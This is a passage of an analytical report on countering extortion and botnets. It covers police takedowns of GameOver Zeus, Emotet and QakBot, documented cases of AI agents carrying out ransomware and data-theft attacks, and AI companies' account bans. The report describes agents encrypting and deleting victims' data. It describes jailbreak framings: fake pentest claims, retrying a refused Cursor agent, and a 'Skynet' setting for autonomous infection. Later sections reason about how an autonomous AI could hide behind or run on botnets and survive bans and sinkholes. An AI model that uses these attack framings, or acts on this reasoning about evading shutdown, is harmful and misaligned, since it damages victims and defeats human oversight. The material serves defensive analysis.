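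3. Police seized servers in 11 countries. CrowdStrike explains that disrupting the operators' own systems at the same time kept them from regaining control in the first few hours.

Researchers quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* estimated that the botnet included 500,000 to 1 million computers, while CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million. CrowdStrike called its count a lower bound because it had removed duplicate identifiers and counted machines sharing an internet address as one. But home internet addresses can change, so its method could also count one computer more than once.

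The operation left owners and internet providers to remove the malware. By July all or nearly all of the active machines communicated only with the substitute server, but the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. In Britain, Addis and Garrick reported that the number of addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds and that many people had downloaded antivirus tools.

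CryptoLocker was easier to stop because it had to contact a server before it could encrypt anything. Once police seized its main servers and defenders took control of its domain names, it could not encrypt new victims' files. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) reports that investigators also found a database of about 500,000 victims, which made it possible to set up a website where people could recover their files.

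A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared on 10 July 2014, six weeks after the takedown, with no peer-to-peer network. Defenders still controlled the old network, so the operators had to start infecting machines again from the beginning. One sinkhole recorded 127 victims four days after the discovery and 429 on 21 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GameOver Zeus Variant Begins Exponential Botnet Build*. The new botnet was growing fast, but 429 machines is less than 0.2% of the roughly 250,000 active in the old one at any one time.

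Defenders also had to keep control of the old network, because its algorithm produced about 52,000 domain names a year and infected machines would keep looking for them. In August 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania issued its *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2015), which required registries to redirect more names before the end of the month. It also let the government keep collecting the addresses of infected machines, but not the contents of their communications. Addis and Garrick asked what would happen when such orders expired and raised the idea of a "registrar of last resort" to hold dangerous names.

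### Emotet

Emotet began as a piece of malware and became a delivery service for ransomware gangs and other criminals. Several hundred servers around the world ran it, according to Dark Reading's *Intl. Law Enforcement Operation Disrupts Emotet Botnet*. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced that investigators had taken control of this infrastructure.

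The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that foreign police, working with the FBI, replaced the Emotet malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had made. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and the file stopped Emotet's operators from communicating with the computers. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the US.

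The police file was also set to disable Emotet on 25 April. Germany's federal police, the BKA, led this part of the operation, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. About a million machines were still infected by then. The file deleted Emotet's services and the entry that started it automatically, but left other files and any other malware in place, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021).

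Remote cleaning raised legal questions because it changed the computers of people who were not suspects and had not consented. Netzpolitik's *Emotet-Takedown*, a German commentary, argues that the BKA probably exceeded its powers and that the action needed legal review, despite its success. A Bundestag paper provides for clear powers for the BKA and the federal police to counter cyberattacks. In a US case against another botnet, Kelihos, the government asked for a search warrant in case a judge decided that its technical measures amounted to searching victims' computers.

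Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines TrickBot had already infected. Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) reports new Emotet emails on 15 November. Researchers thought the revived botnet was small and doubted it could regain its former size within months.

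TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Companies removed 94% of its core servers in October 2020, but it was the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims over 11 months. They don't explain how it recovered, but if infected machines can still reach one working server, it could direct them to new ones.

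### QakBot

QakBot was another botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into companies' networks. On 29 August 2023 the US government announced Operation Duck Hunt, for which the FBI and Justice Department had obtained court orders to seize servers and remove the malware from infected machines, according to Krebs on Security (2023).

The FBI gained access to QakBot's systems and redirected its traffic through servers the FBI controlled. Those servers instructed infected machines to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Agents identified more than 700,000 infected machines, over 200,000 of them in the US. Krebs on Security reported removals from tens of thousands of machines, so 700,000 shouldn't be taken as the number cleaned. Industrial Cyber's *FBI, Justice Department launch multinational cyber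 takedown of Qakbot botnet* noted that the uninstaller left other malware on the machines. The authorities also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

QakBot reappeared in December 2023, when Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that spread a new version. In May 2025 a new phase of Operation Endgame targeted QakBot and TrickBot again. That month US prosecutors charged a Russian, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the QakBot group. They alleged that after 2023 he and his partners kept attacking companies without the botnet, by flooding employees with emails and then tricking them into granting access. If that is true, the 2023 takedown removed the group's network but left it able to help ransomware gangs.

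| Botnet | Infected machines identified | What happened to the malware | When it came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million (estimate) | It stayed until owners or providers removed it | After six weeks, on a few hundred new machines |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million | A police file disabled it in April | After almost ten months, through TrickBot |
| QakBot, 2023 | More than 700,000 | An FBI uninstaller removed it from some machines | After less than four months, in a small campaign |

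### What made these takedowns possible

All three botnets had a point from which someone could control most of the machines. Emotet and QakBot had servers that could send files to infected computers. GameOver Zeus was designed to avoid this weakness, but its machines accepted the lists of peers they received. It also used digital signatures to stop outsiders from issuing some kinds of command, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Gameover Zeus Cryptolocker*. Defenders don't seem to have needed to forge those commands, because changing which computers the machines contacted was enough.

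Defenders also needed help from companies and authorities in many countries. Emotet spread partly through websites hacked without their owners' knowledge. The FBI warned more than 20 American hosting providers, and authorities in more than 50 countries received similar warnings. CryptoLocker used seven domain endings, and US courts could compel the American registries but not the British or Russian ones. Nominet, which runs .uk, flagged CryptoLocker's domain names for manual review, and the Russian registry blocked them voluntarily. If a registry had refused, criminals could have registered a name there and waited for infected machines to find it.

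Courts decided what police could do once they controlled a botnet. The American orders for GameOver Zeus allowed police to redirect infected computers to a safe server, called a sinkhole, but did not involve removing software. The orders for QakBot allowed removal. Removal is more useful because a computer that is only redirected stays infected, and criminals could regain control of it if the sinkhole closed. Even after removal, the computer may contain other malware, and Emotet returned through one such program, TrickBot.

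Surprise mattered because the operators could have changed their software within a day. An AI that monitored its network constantly could react sooner than a human group, but speed would help only while it could still reach its machines. After police replaced Emotet's update file, its operators did not regain those machines in the nearly three months before the malware was uninstalled.

Sinkholing mainly targets an attacker's resources, since a botnet needs a control point whether a human or an AI runs it. It doesn't affect the operators' skills, however. Brett Stone-Gross of Dell SecureWorks warned that nothing stopped the GameOver Zeus group from building a new botnet from scratch, according to eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*. Peterson thought a botnet like GameOver Zeus could employ 50 or more people. An AI that could do their work might rebuild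 faster, though it would still have to infect new machines.

An AI with no human operator would also be an odd defendant, because nobody could obey an injunction on its behalf. The GameOver Zeus injunction named Evgeniy Bogachev, the alleged leader, and four people known only by nicknames, who Peterson thought had enough control to obey an order to stop. But the orders that mattered in practice went to American registries and internet providers, and a court could presumably still issue those.

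### An AI that hides behind infected computers

An AI could run on a rented machine and use infected computers only as relays to hide where its traffic came from, as human criminals already do. The new version of GameOver Zeus hid its control servers behind a botnet rented from another group. That botnet typically had several hundred to several thousand machines, and dozens of malware families had used it within a year.

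Relays make an attacker harder to find, but each one must pass the traffic on, so investigators can follow it. In November 2013 the FBI found a CryptoLocker control server in the US. With a court's approval, agents recorded its connections and saw that it was contacting another server in Britain. British authorities monitored that server and found that it exchanged most of its data with one in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg server's logs showed an administrator connecting from a Swiss IP address, and the same address appeared in the records of Bogachev's account with an American online service.

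The same method would work against an AI, though it might not lead to a person. Taking over the relays wouldn't stop the AI, whose model would be running elsewhere, but it would expose some of the AI's traffic and force it to find new relays.

### An AI that runs on infected computers

Criminals have long used infected computers for their processing power. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues describe how botnet operators mined cryptocurrency and sold DDoS attacks but struggled to make much money from either. Mining suits a botnet because each computer can work separately. A large AI model is much harder to run across a botnet because its files are too big for one ordinary computer and its parts have to exchange data constantly.

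Suppose someone splits a language model into 20 parts, each on a different home computer, and passing data from one computer to the next takes 50 milliseconds. The model writes one fragment of text at a time, and each fragment must pass through all 20 parts, which takes at least a second. A 2,000-fragment answer therefore takes more than half an hour. The network could work on several answers at once, which would help an AI with many tasks more than an AI trying to react quickly to a defender.

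Home computers are also unreliable. Of the 500,000 to 1 million machines infected with GameOver Zeus, only about 250,000 were active at any given time, partly because owners switch their computers off. If a model is split across 20 machines, each available half the time independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are available is about one in a million. Keeping ten copies of each part raises the chance of having the whole model available to 98%, but it takes 200 computers with suitable graphics processors, and most home and office computers don't have them.

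The best evidence that a large AI model can run on computers spread across the world comes from a volunteer project rather than a botnet. In 2022 the Petals project ran a large language model across ordinary graphics cards connected over the internet, at about one fragment of text per second. The volunteers wanted to take part, so they had no reason to remove the software. An AI running secretly on other people's computers would also have to keep the owners from noticing the heavy use of their graphics cards.

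Smaller models don't need fast connections between machines, because each can run on a single gaming graphics card. If one in 50 of GameOver Zeus's 250,000 active machines had such a card, 5,000 machines could each run their own agent. A sinkhole could cut those agents off from one another, but they could keep working with the instructions they already had. Police might also be unable to send them an uninstaller, because agents that didn't check for updates would never download it.

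Agents working alone could not share what they learned, fix a flaw in every copy or stop two of them from extorting the same company. They would need a communication channel for that, and defenders could try to take it over, as they did with GameOver Zeus's peer lists. Digital signatures would help the agents reject false orders, but something has to hold the secret key that signs the real ones. If only one machine holds it, investigators have a single target again, and if every machine holds it, capturing any one of them could let investigators issue orders to the rest.

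No documented botnet seems to have run language models on its own machines, so this design remains hypothetical. The agent that Symantec's researchers captured in 2026 used other people's AI services instead, so it didn't need a good graphics card on every infected computer.

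## How much of an extortion attack have AI agents carried out so far?

By late 2026 criminals had used AI agents for almost every step of an extortion attack, from breaking in to bargaining over the ransom. Nobody has documented an attack in which agents did every step without human help. The closest case is JADEPUFFER, which the cloud security firm Sysdig reported in July 2026 and called the first ransomware operation that a language model had driven from start to finish.

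### How JADEPUFFER attacked a database

Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for the unidentified operator behind the attack, though many news stories use it for the AI agent. Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER* how the agent worked on two machines, one after the other.

The attack began on a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The server had a known flaw that let outsiders run code on it without logging in. The agent searched the server for passwords, cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to commercial AI models, which criminals can use to run them at someone else's expense. It also copied Langflow's own database, tried default passwords on neighbouring systems and set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

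The real target was a different server, which held a company's database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need to run. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password and used that access to create an account for itself in Nacos. Its login to that account failed. Twelve seconds later the agent tested two possible causes at once, and 19 seconds after that it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created another by a different method, after which the login worked.

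The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and left a ransom note as a new table in the database. It then deleted whole databases. A comment in its code described them as already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that the agent had copied anything there.

The agent had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, without saving it or sending it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying, but this may be slightly too certain. The agent kept correcting its commands, so it evidently saw their results. The key may therefore have survived in the agent's record of the session, though the operator would have had to know to look there.

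### Was a model really in control?

Sysdig saw the commands the agent sent, more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short period, but not the model or its instructions. It inferred the rest from those commands.

Much of the code contained comments explaining each step, including which databases were likely to give the best return. People rarely annotate a command they will use only once, but language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could have copied it from a chatbot.

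The speed of the corrections is better evidence that no person was passing commands from the model to the target. Someone using a chatbot might just manage one such fix in 31 seconds, but the agent made similar corrections throughout the session, each addressing the specific cause of the failure. It also acted on ordinary text that someone had planted on the target, which an automated scanner would have ignored.

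### A payment address that may belong to a stranger

The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. But the address is also a working wallet, with 737 recorded transactions and about 46 bitcoin received. Someone moves every deposit out immediately, so the balance is zero.

Clark offers two explanations and can't choose between them. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, and the wallet may belong to somebody who collects stray payments. Any ransom would then have gone to that person, not the operator. Alternatively, the operator may control the wallet and have given its address to the agent. The operator could then have collected a ransom, but would have had no key to give in return unless the session record contained it.

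An address of this type has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values (about 10⁴⁸), so a newly created one would not match the documentation's example by chance. The address could belong to the operator only if they already controlled the example address. A mistake by the model is therefore more likely, though not certain.

The note also gave an email address, so even if the wallet belonged to a stranger, the operator could have sent a different payment address to any victim who emailed before paying.

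### What the person supplied

Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that the attack was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making", but that a person had set up the operation, chosen the victim and provided the servers that controlled the attack and were meant to hold stolen data. The database password probably came from a person too. Sysdig did not see the agent find it on the victim's systems, and CyberScoop inferred that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in.

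Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel objects to the impression that the attack was fully automated. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he argues that the operator looks like an amateur who released a model without making sure that it stored the keys or gave the right payment address. He worries that people will blame the software and forget the person, who can be held responsible. Walton treats the address as a mistake, a question Sysdig had left open, but his main point agrees with what Clark told CyberScoop. A person decided to attack, and the agent chose the steps between the break-in and the ransom note.

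Nobody outside Sysdig seems to have confirmed its account of JADEPUFFER. WatchGuard, another security firm, notes that most of what is known about the attack comes from Sysdig's research. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* calls JADEPUFFER an autonomous agent, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of news articles. Sysdig sells protection against this kind of attack, though it published enough technical detail for others to check parts of its account.

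Some of that detail suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy. Clark mentions a "jail", meaning an isolated environment, and whoever planted the text must have expected an AI agent to find it. If the server was a decoy, Sysdig could see the agent's commands very clearly but probably knew less about the damage to the database server, which it describes as a real production system.

### ENCFORGE fixed the missing key

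The operator returned to the same Langflow server within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links the two attacks by the email address, which appeared in both ransom notes. The reuse suggests the operator did read the mail. In the new note, the operator gave no Bitcoin address and told victims to email for payment instructions, which would also avoid a repeat of the earlier confusion.

This time the agent tried to install a purpose-built encryption program called ENCFORGE. It targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models and their training data. The program encrypts files with a random key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can decrypt the random key, so the operator no longer needs the agent to save it and could, in principle, sell victims a working key.

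The agent's part was to get the program running. Its download failed, so over the next five and a half minutes it wrote and revised a series of scripts until it could copy the program from the isolated environment it had entered to the underlying machine. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote ENCFORGE itself.

ENCFORGE can't send data out and Sysdig saw no leak site, so the operator's only threat was the loss of the files. Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's AI model costs $75,000 to $500,000. He writes that companies often can't restore encrypted models, but also that a backup would restore a company's files as they were when the backup was made. The threat is therefore weak against anyone who keeps offline copies.

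Labels in the agent's commands suggested that the operator was tracking several targets, but The Hacker News (2026) noted that Sysdig disclosed no other victims.

### Aur0ra and 3AM kept people in the attack

People carried out Aur0ra's break-ins and launched its ransomware, and AI agents worked only on the steps in between. According to Help Net Security, three victims whose networks the agents came to control later appeared on the group's leak site. Sophos recovered instructions in which operators directed the agents much as a manager would. In one, an operator told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less likely to be detected.

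The group had also left a server exposed, where the firm Gambit Security found 28 of the group's conversations with an agent in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. Mediafax's *Hackeri vorbitori de rusă au păcălit un agent AI să-i ajute*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the agent refused some requests, and that the attackers restarted the conversation and insisted they were only running a test.

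Estimates differ on how many companies they attacked this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports Gambit's figure of ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. Reuters counted at least seven and identified six of them independently. Another firm, CloudSEK, found that Aur0ra had claimed at least 20 victims in total, but it is unclear how many of those attacks involved AI.

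Gambit's Eyal Sela estimates that the agent let the attackers work 30–50% faster. At the top of that range, a three-day job would take two days. The attackers could presumably have done the work without the agent, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to any one break-in.

In the 3AM attack on British schools, Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it inferred from the commands and their timing how the work was divided between a person and a model. The commands had features typical of a model's writing, such as numbered versions of the same script and mistakes about the backup software. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* reports that nine retries of failed commands came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten everything. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggested to Baciu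 that a person was choosing the tasks.

He also acknowledges that a person may have been copying commands and results between the victim's network and a chatbot. The delays were long enough for that, so the timings are better evidence that a model wrote the commands than that it ran them. ITPro reports that the security firm Huntress, which saw the same attack, reached a similar conclusion and had noticed similar behaviour in several other ransomware intrusions in 2026.

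According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attack lasted from 10 to 19 September. The attacker took passwords from the backup system, created two hidden administrator accounts and copied out 40 finance-related files. On the last day, the attacker linked three separate account systems in about three hours, which made it possible to reach other schools, and then encrypted 37 of the 50 machines within reach. Baciu thinks the linking suited a model because it involves reading errors and trying again, but he calls this an interpretation rather than a finding. Nobody knows how the attacker first got in.

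### Newer cases cover the beginning and end of an attack

Two reports from autumn 2026 describe agents breaking into systems themselves. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed a campaign from the operator's server. Three sets of AI agents, working almost unattended, began 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September and compromised at least 27 companies. If each attempt cost $25, each compromised company cost at most about $97 (105 × 25 ÷ 27).

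The operator of that campaign stole payment card details, so there was no ransom to negotiate. In one case the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. An extortionist who made that mistake would have nothing to sell back to the victim, as with JADEPUFFER's unsaved key.

In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to compare software before and after security updates, work out which flaws the updates fixed and write code to exploit them. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) reports that the hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites, and that Google thought this was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. This attack was not an extortion case either.

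Criminals have most recently started using AI to bargain with victims, although one had already used Anthropic's Claude to help set ransom demands in 2025. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) describes Russian hackers who stole hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company and used AI to decide how much to demand and to negotiate payment. NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026) attributes the attack to a single hacker, who also used AI for the break-in and asked for $500,000 not to publish the files. If that account is right, AI took part in more stages of this extortion than in Aur0ra's attacks. A person still gave the orders, and none of these cases shows an agent receiving a ransom or converting it into ordinary currency.

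People still make the important decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes a Rhysida ransomware affiliate who used an AI coding agent to explore networks, build tools and keep track of the work. CloudSEK, which published its findings on 29 November, concluded that people controlled the targets, the scope and the most sensitive actions.

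Researchers learned about Rhysida's agents because the affiliate left a server open to the internet, as Aur0ra had done. Operators who protect their servers don't appear in this evidence, and they may have given agents more or less of the work.

The number of attacks is a poor guide to what agents do. The new group n0n claimed 124 named victims in November, more than any other group. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026), Rebecca Moody of the research firm Comparitech credits AI with n0n's rapid rise. But TechRadar's *Mastercard and Visa data leaked in breach* reports evidence only that n0n used coding agents to develop and maintain its tools. Victims had confirmed only 74 of the 1,122 attacks that all groups claimed that month.

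### Who did what, and which levers applied

The table covers the three ransomware cases with the most detail. "Unclear" means investigators could not tell a person's work from a model's or have not published an answer.

| Step | JADEPUFFER | Aur0ra | 3AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Person | Person | Probably a person |
| Breaking in | Probably the agent, with a database password that probably came from a person | Person | Unclear |
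| Exploring the network and finding passwords | Agent | Agent, on a person's instructions | Person chose tasks, and a model probably handled retries |
| Gaining administrator control | Agent | Agent, in some networks | Unclear |
| Copying data out | No evidence that it happened | Unclear | Unclear |
| Encrypting files | Agent | Person | Unclear |
| Writing the ransom note | Agent | Unclear | Unclear |
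| Negotiating and collecting payment | No evidence that it happened | Unclear | Unclear |

Aur0ra remained vulnerable to every kind of countermeasure. It gave its associates AI technology for testing whether tools could get past security software, so it depended on people who could cheat it or inform on it. Its members could be frightened or arrested, and because they were careless with a server, researchers obtained their conversations and the names of victims. The group also used commercial AI models, and the providers could cut off its access.

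3AM is a ransomware-as-a-service group, so distrust between the core group and its affiliates could still hurt it, whether a person or an AI types the commands. The attacker worked from a machine without security software, which the schools could have installed on every machine, as Bitdefender recommends. They could also have checked each new link between account systems, since such links are rare.

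Tactics that target cooperation among criminals had little to act on in the JADEPUFFER attack, because Sysdig found no connection to any established group. Measures on the victim's side would have worked well. The Langflow flaw had been on a US government list of actively exploited flaws since May 2025, and updating the software would have fixed it. Anyone who knew about the missing key also had a strong reason not to pay.

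An arrest would still stop the operator, but nobody has publicly identified them. The operation relied on a few rented servers, one of them in Google's cloud, and a single mailbox, all of which were easier to reach than the operator. The mailbox stayed in use after Sysdig published its address. Closing it would have cut the operator off from ENCFORGE's victims, but also left the victims unable to buy a key.

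## Can AI companies stop an extortion campaign by closing accounts?

A company that sells access to an AI model can close an attacker's account without a warrant or an arrest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has cut off several extortionists this way since 2025. A ban works best against an attacker who has only one way to access a model, and by 2026 some attackers had others. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which chooses what to publish about the misuse of its own product.

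### What a provider can see and do

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider handles every request and every answer, including the commands an agent writes for use on a victim's network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company looks for suspicious activity with its own tools and tips from partners, then investigates what the user was doing. A provider can respond in five main ways:

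- It can block a single request. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that stop requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive.
- It can close the account.
- It can warn victims and the authorities.
- It can share indicators, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, with other companies.
- It can withdraw the model from everyone. Governments can force this too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

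Providers also have to distinguish criminals from security professionals, who test their clients' networks with many of the same techniques. Anthropic lets defenders apply for wider access, but criminals have often claimed to be security testers.

### The extortion campaign run with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

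The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code consulted throughout the work. The file claimed that the user was testing networks under official contracts. The agent then helped with each stage:

1. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for ones that might let the attacker in.
2. It helped to break into networks, collected logins and rewrote tools that security software had detected.
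3. It copied out and sorted the data, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents.
4. It studied victims' finances to decide how much to ask for, then wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's own figures and regulators.

In the notes, the criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and in a few cases more, and gave victims 48 to 72 hours to respond. The criminal encrypted nothing and relied on the threat of publication.

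Anthropic said Claude Code made both strategic and tactical decisions in the GTG-2002 campaign, but later wrote that people had still been directing the work. The campaign therefore counts as a case of a human-directed agent.

Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners and began building a classifier, a program trained to recognise this kind of activity. It did not say how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed it, or whether any victim paid.

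The ban took away the agent but not the stolen data, so the criminal could have kept threatening existing victims by email. It helped organisations the criminal had not yet reached. At 17 victims a month, catching the campaign a week earlier would have spared about four of them.

### Ten days to close an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

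During the ten-day investigation that followed detection, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Closing the first account stops some of the harm but may warn the attacker before the others are found. The FBI, by contrast, kept its access to Hive secret for six months.

The group was hard to detect because its software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

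Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other banned users and found that it used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because an agent carried out the techniques one after another with little human help. A provider that judges each request separately could miss this pattern.

A ten-day investigation is less useful against extortionists, who can steal enough in an afternoon to make a threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. They went from one stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

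### Do banned users come back?

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They counted each account as a separate attacker, so someone who returned under a new name would apparently be counted twice. They did not measure how often that happened.

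Anthropic's September 2026 report covers some of the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic banned the ShinyHunters affiliates, who had taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. It also banned a group of Chinese-speaking spies, GTG-10007, and added monitoring to catch related accounts, which suggests it expected them to try again.

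Other abusers prepared for bans. Some propaganda operators using Claude rotated their accounts or went through third-party services. The largest case involved copying a model by collecting its answers. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. That averages about 850 requests per account, so closing one account would have removed less than 0.03% of the traffic. An extortion gang would rarely have the resources to operate on that scale.

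Bans disrupt an attacker most when detection is fast and replacing access is slow. In a simple model, a provider takes *d* days to detect an attacker, who then needs *r* days to find new access, so the attacker can work for *d* ÷ (*d* + *r*) of the time. If detection takes three weeks and replacement takes two days, that is 91%. If detection takes one day instead, it falls to 33%. But an attacker with spare access ready has an *r* close to zero and loses almost no working time, however fast the provider is.

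### Another company's model, or a downloaded one

An attacker whose account is closed can most easily replace it with one from a different provider, and the Aur0ra group already used several companies' models. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Sharing indicators may help the next company recognise the attacker, but only if that company checks them and acts.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model doesn't need an account that a company could close, because anyone can download the model's files and run them without the developer's involvement. The developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. But the attacker needs a suitable machine, and the model will probably be weaker than the best hosted ones.

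That difference still seems to matter to some criminals. A Russian-speaking group called GTG-50020, which had tried to extort $1.5 million to $2.5 million from one victim, tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The group could have downloaded a free model far more easily, though it may also have wanted access it could sell.

### Running on someone else's access

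LLMjacking means using someone else's access to an AI model through a stolen key or an unprotected server. Sysdig, which coined the term in May 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

An API key is a code that lets a program use a customer's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had them. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys, which helped hide his requests among those of real customers. All these keys came from customers, and Anthropic says the attackers never got into its own systems.

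A provider can still see what someone does with a stolen key and can cancel it. But the account belongs to a legitimate customer, whose normal use makes the attack harder to notice, and cancelling the key may stop that customer's work. Attackers can also buy replacements. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the firm Pillar Security found a seller offering stolen access to models from more than 30 providers at well below the normal price.

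An AI company cannot see an extortionist using its model on someone else's unprotected server. Many organisations run open-weight models on their own machines with Ollama, software that does not ask for a password by default. Early in 2026, researchers at SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries, Infobae reports. About half could carry out actions as well as write text. If the owners secured 99% of them, 1,750 would remain open, although many may run models too weak for a complicated attack.

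Criminals already use such servers against other people. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of decoys that recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI systems. Between March and May 2026, three operators tried to run attack tools through the decoys, and one was targeting a working French auction site.

### What Symantec's decoy recorded

The agent that Symantec caught with its honeypot and described in October 2026 combined these methods. Its operators had contacted the decoy during the summer, in the belief that a real model would carry out their instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) gives the most detail:

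- The instructions came with about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets, breaking into web applications, copying databases and controlling a botnet.
- The text tried to override a commercial model's safety training by presenting the theft of passwords as ordinary programming.
- A setting that the operators called "Skynet" told the model to find targets, infect them and install cryptocurrency miners without asking permission.
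- A day later a second request arrived from another address. It contained a script for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, apparently written for servers that handle camera video.

Symantec did not run the instructions or the script, so they show only what the operators intended. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for open AI services, so the total is weak evidence about this agent. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not report how many attackers were involved or how many victims they compromised.

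The agent also had tools for finding more leaked keys and open services. Symantec thought the operators meant it to sustain itself, with each break-in providing access for the next. If that worked, a ban would do little to stop it. This agent was also directed by humans, who had written its instructions for theft and mining rather than extortion.

### Does a ban need a human attacker?

A ban doesn't rely on greed, fear or pride, so it would work on an AI as well as on a person. But it works only if the attacker depends on a company that is watching and willing to act.

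| Where the model runs | Who could cut it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A provider, through the attacker's account | The provider | The attacker can open another account or change provider |
| A provider, through a stolen key | The provider or the key's owner | The attacker may have more keys |
| Someone else's unprotected server | The server's owner | The owner may never notice |
| A machine the attacker owns or rents | Police, or the company that rents it out | Someone has to find the machine first |
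| The developer's own servers | The developer | The developer may notice too late |

A ban could disrupt an autonomous AI more than it would a human criminal. When Anthropic closed GTG-2002's accounts, the criminal lost a tool but could still work by hand. An AI that ran only on a hosted model could do nothing after a ban unless it had already arranged access to another model.

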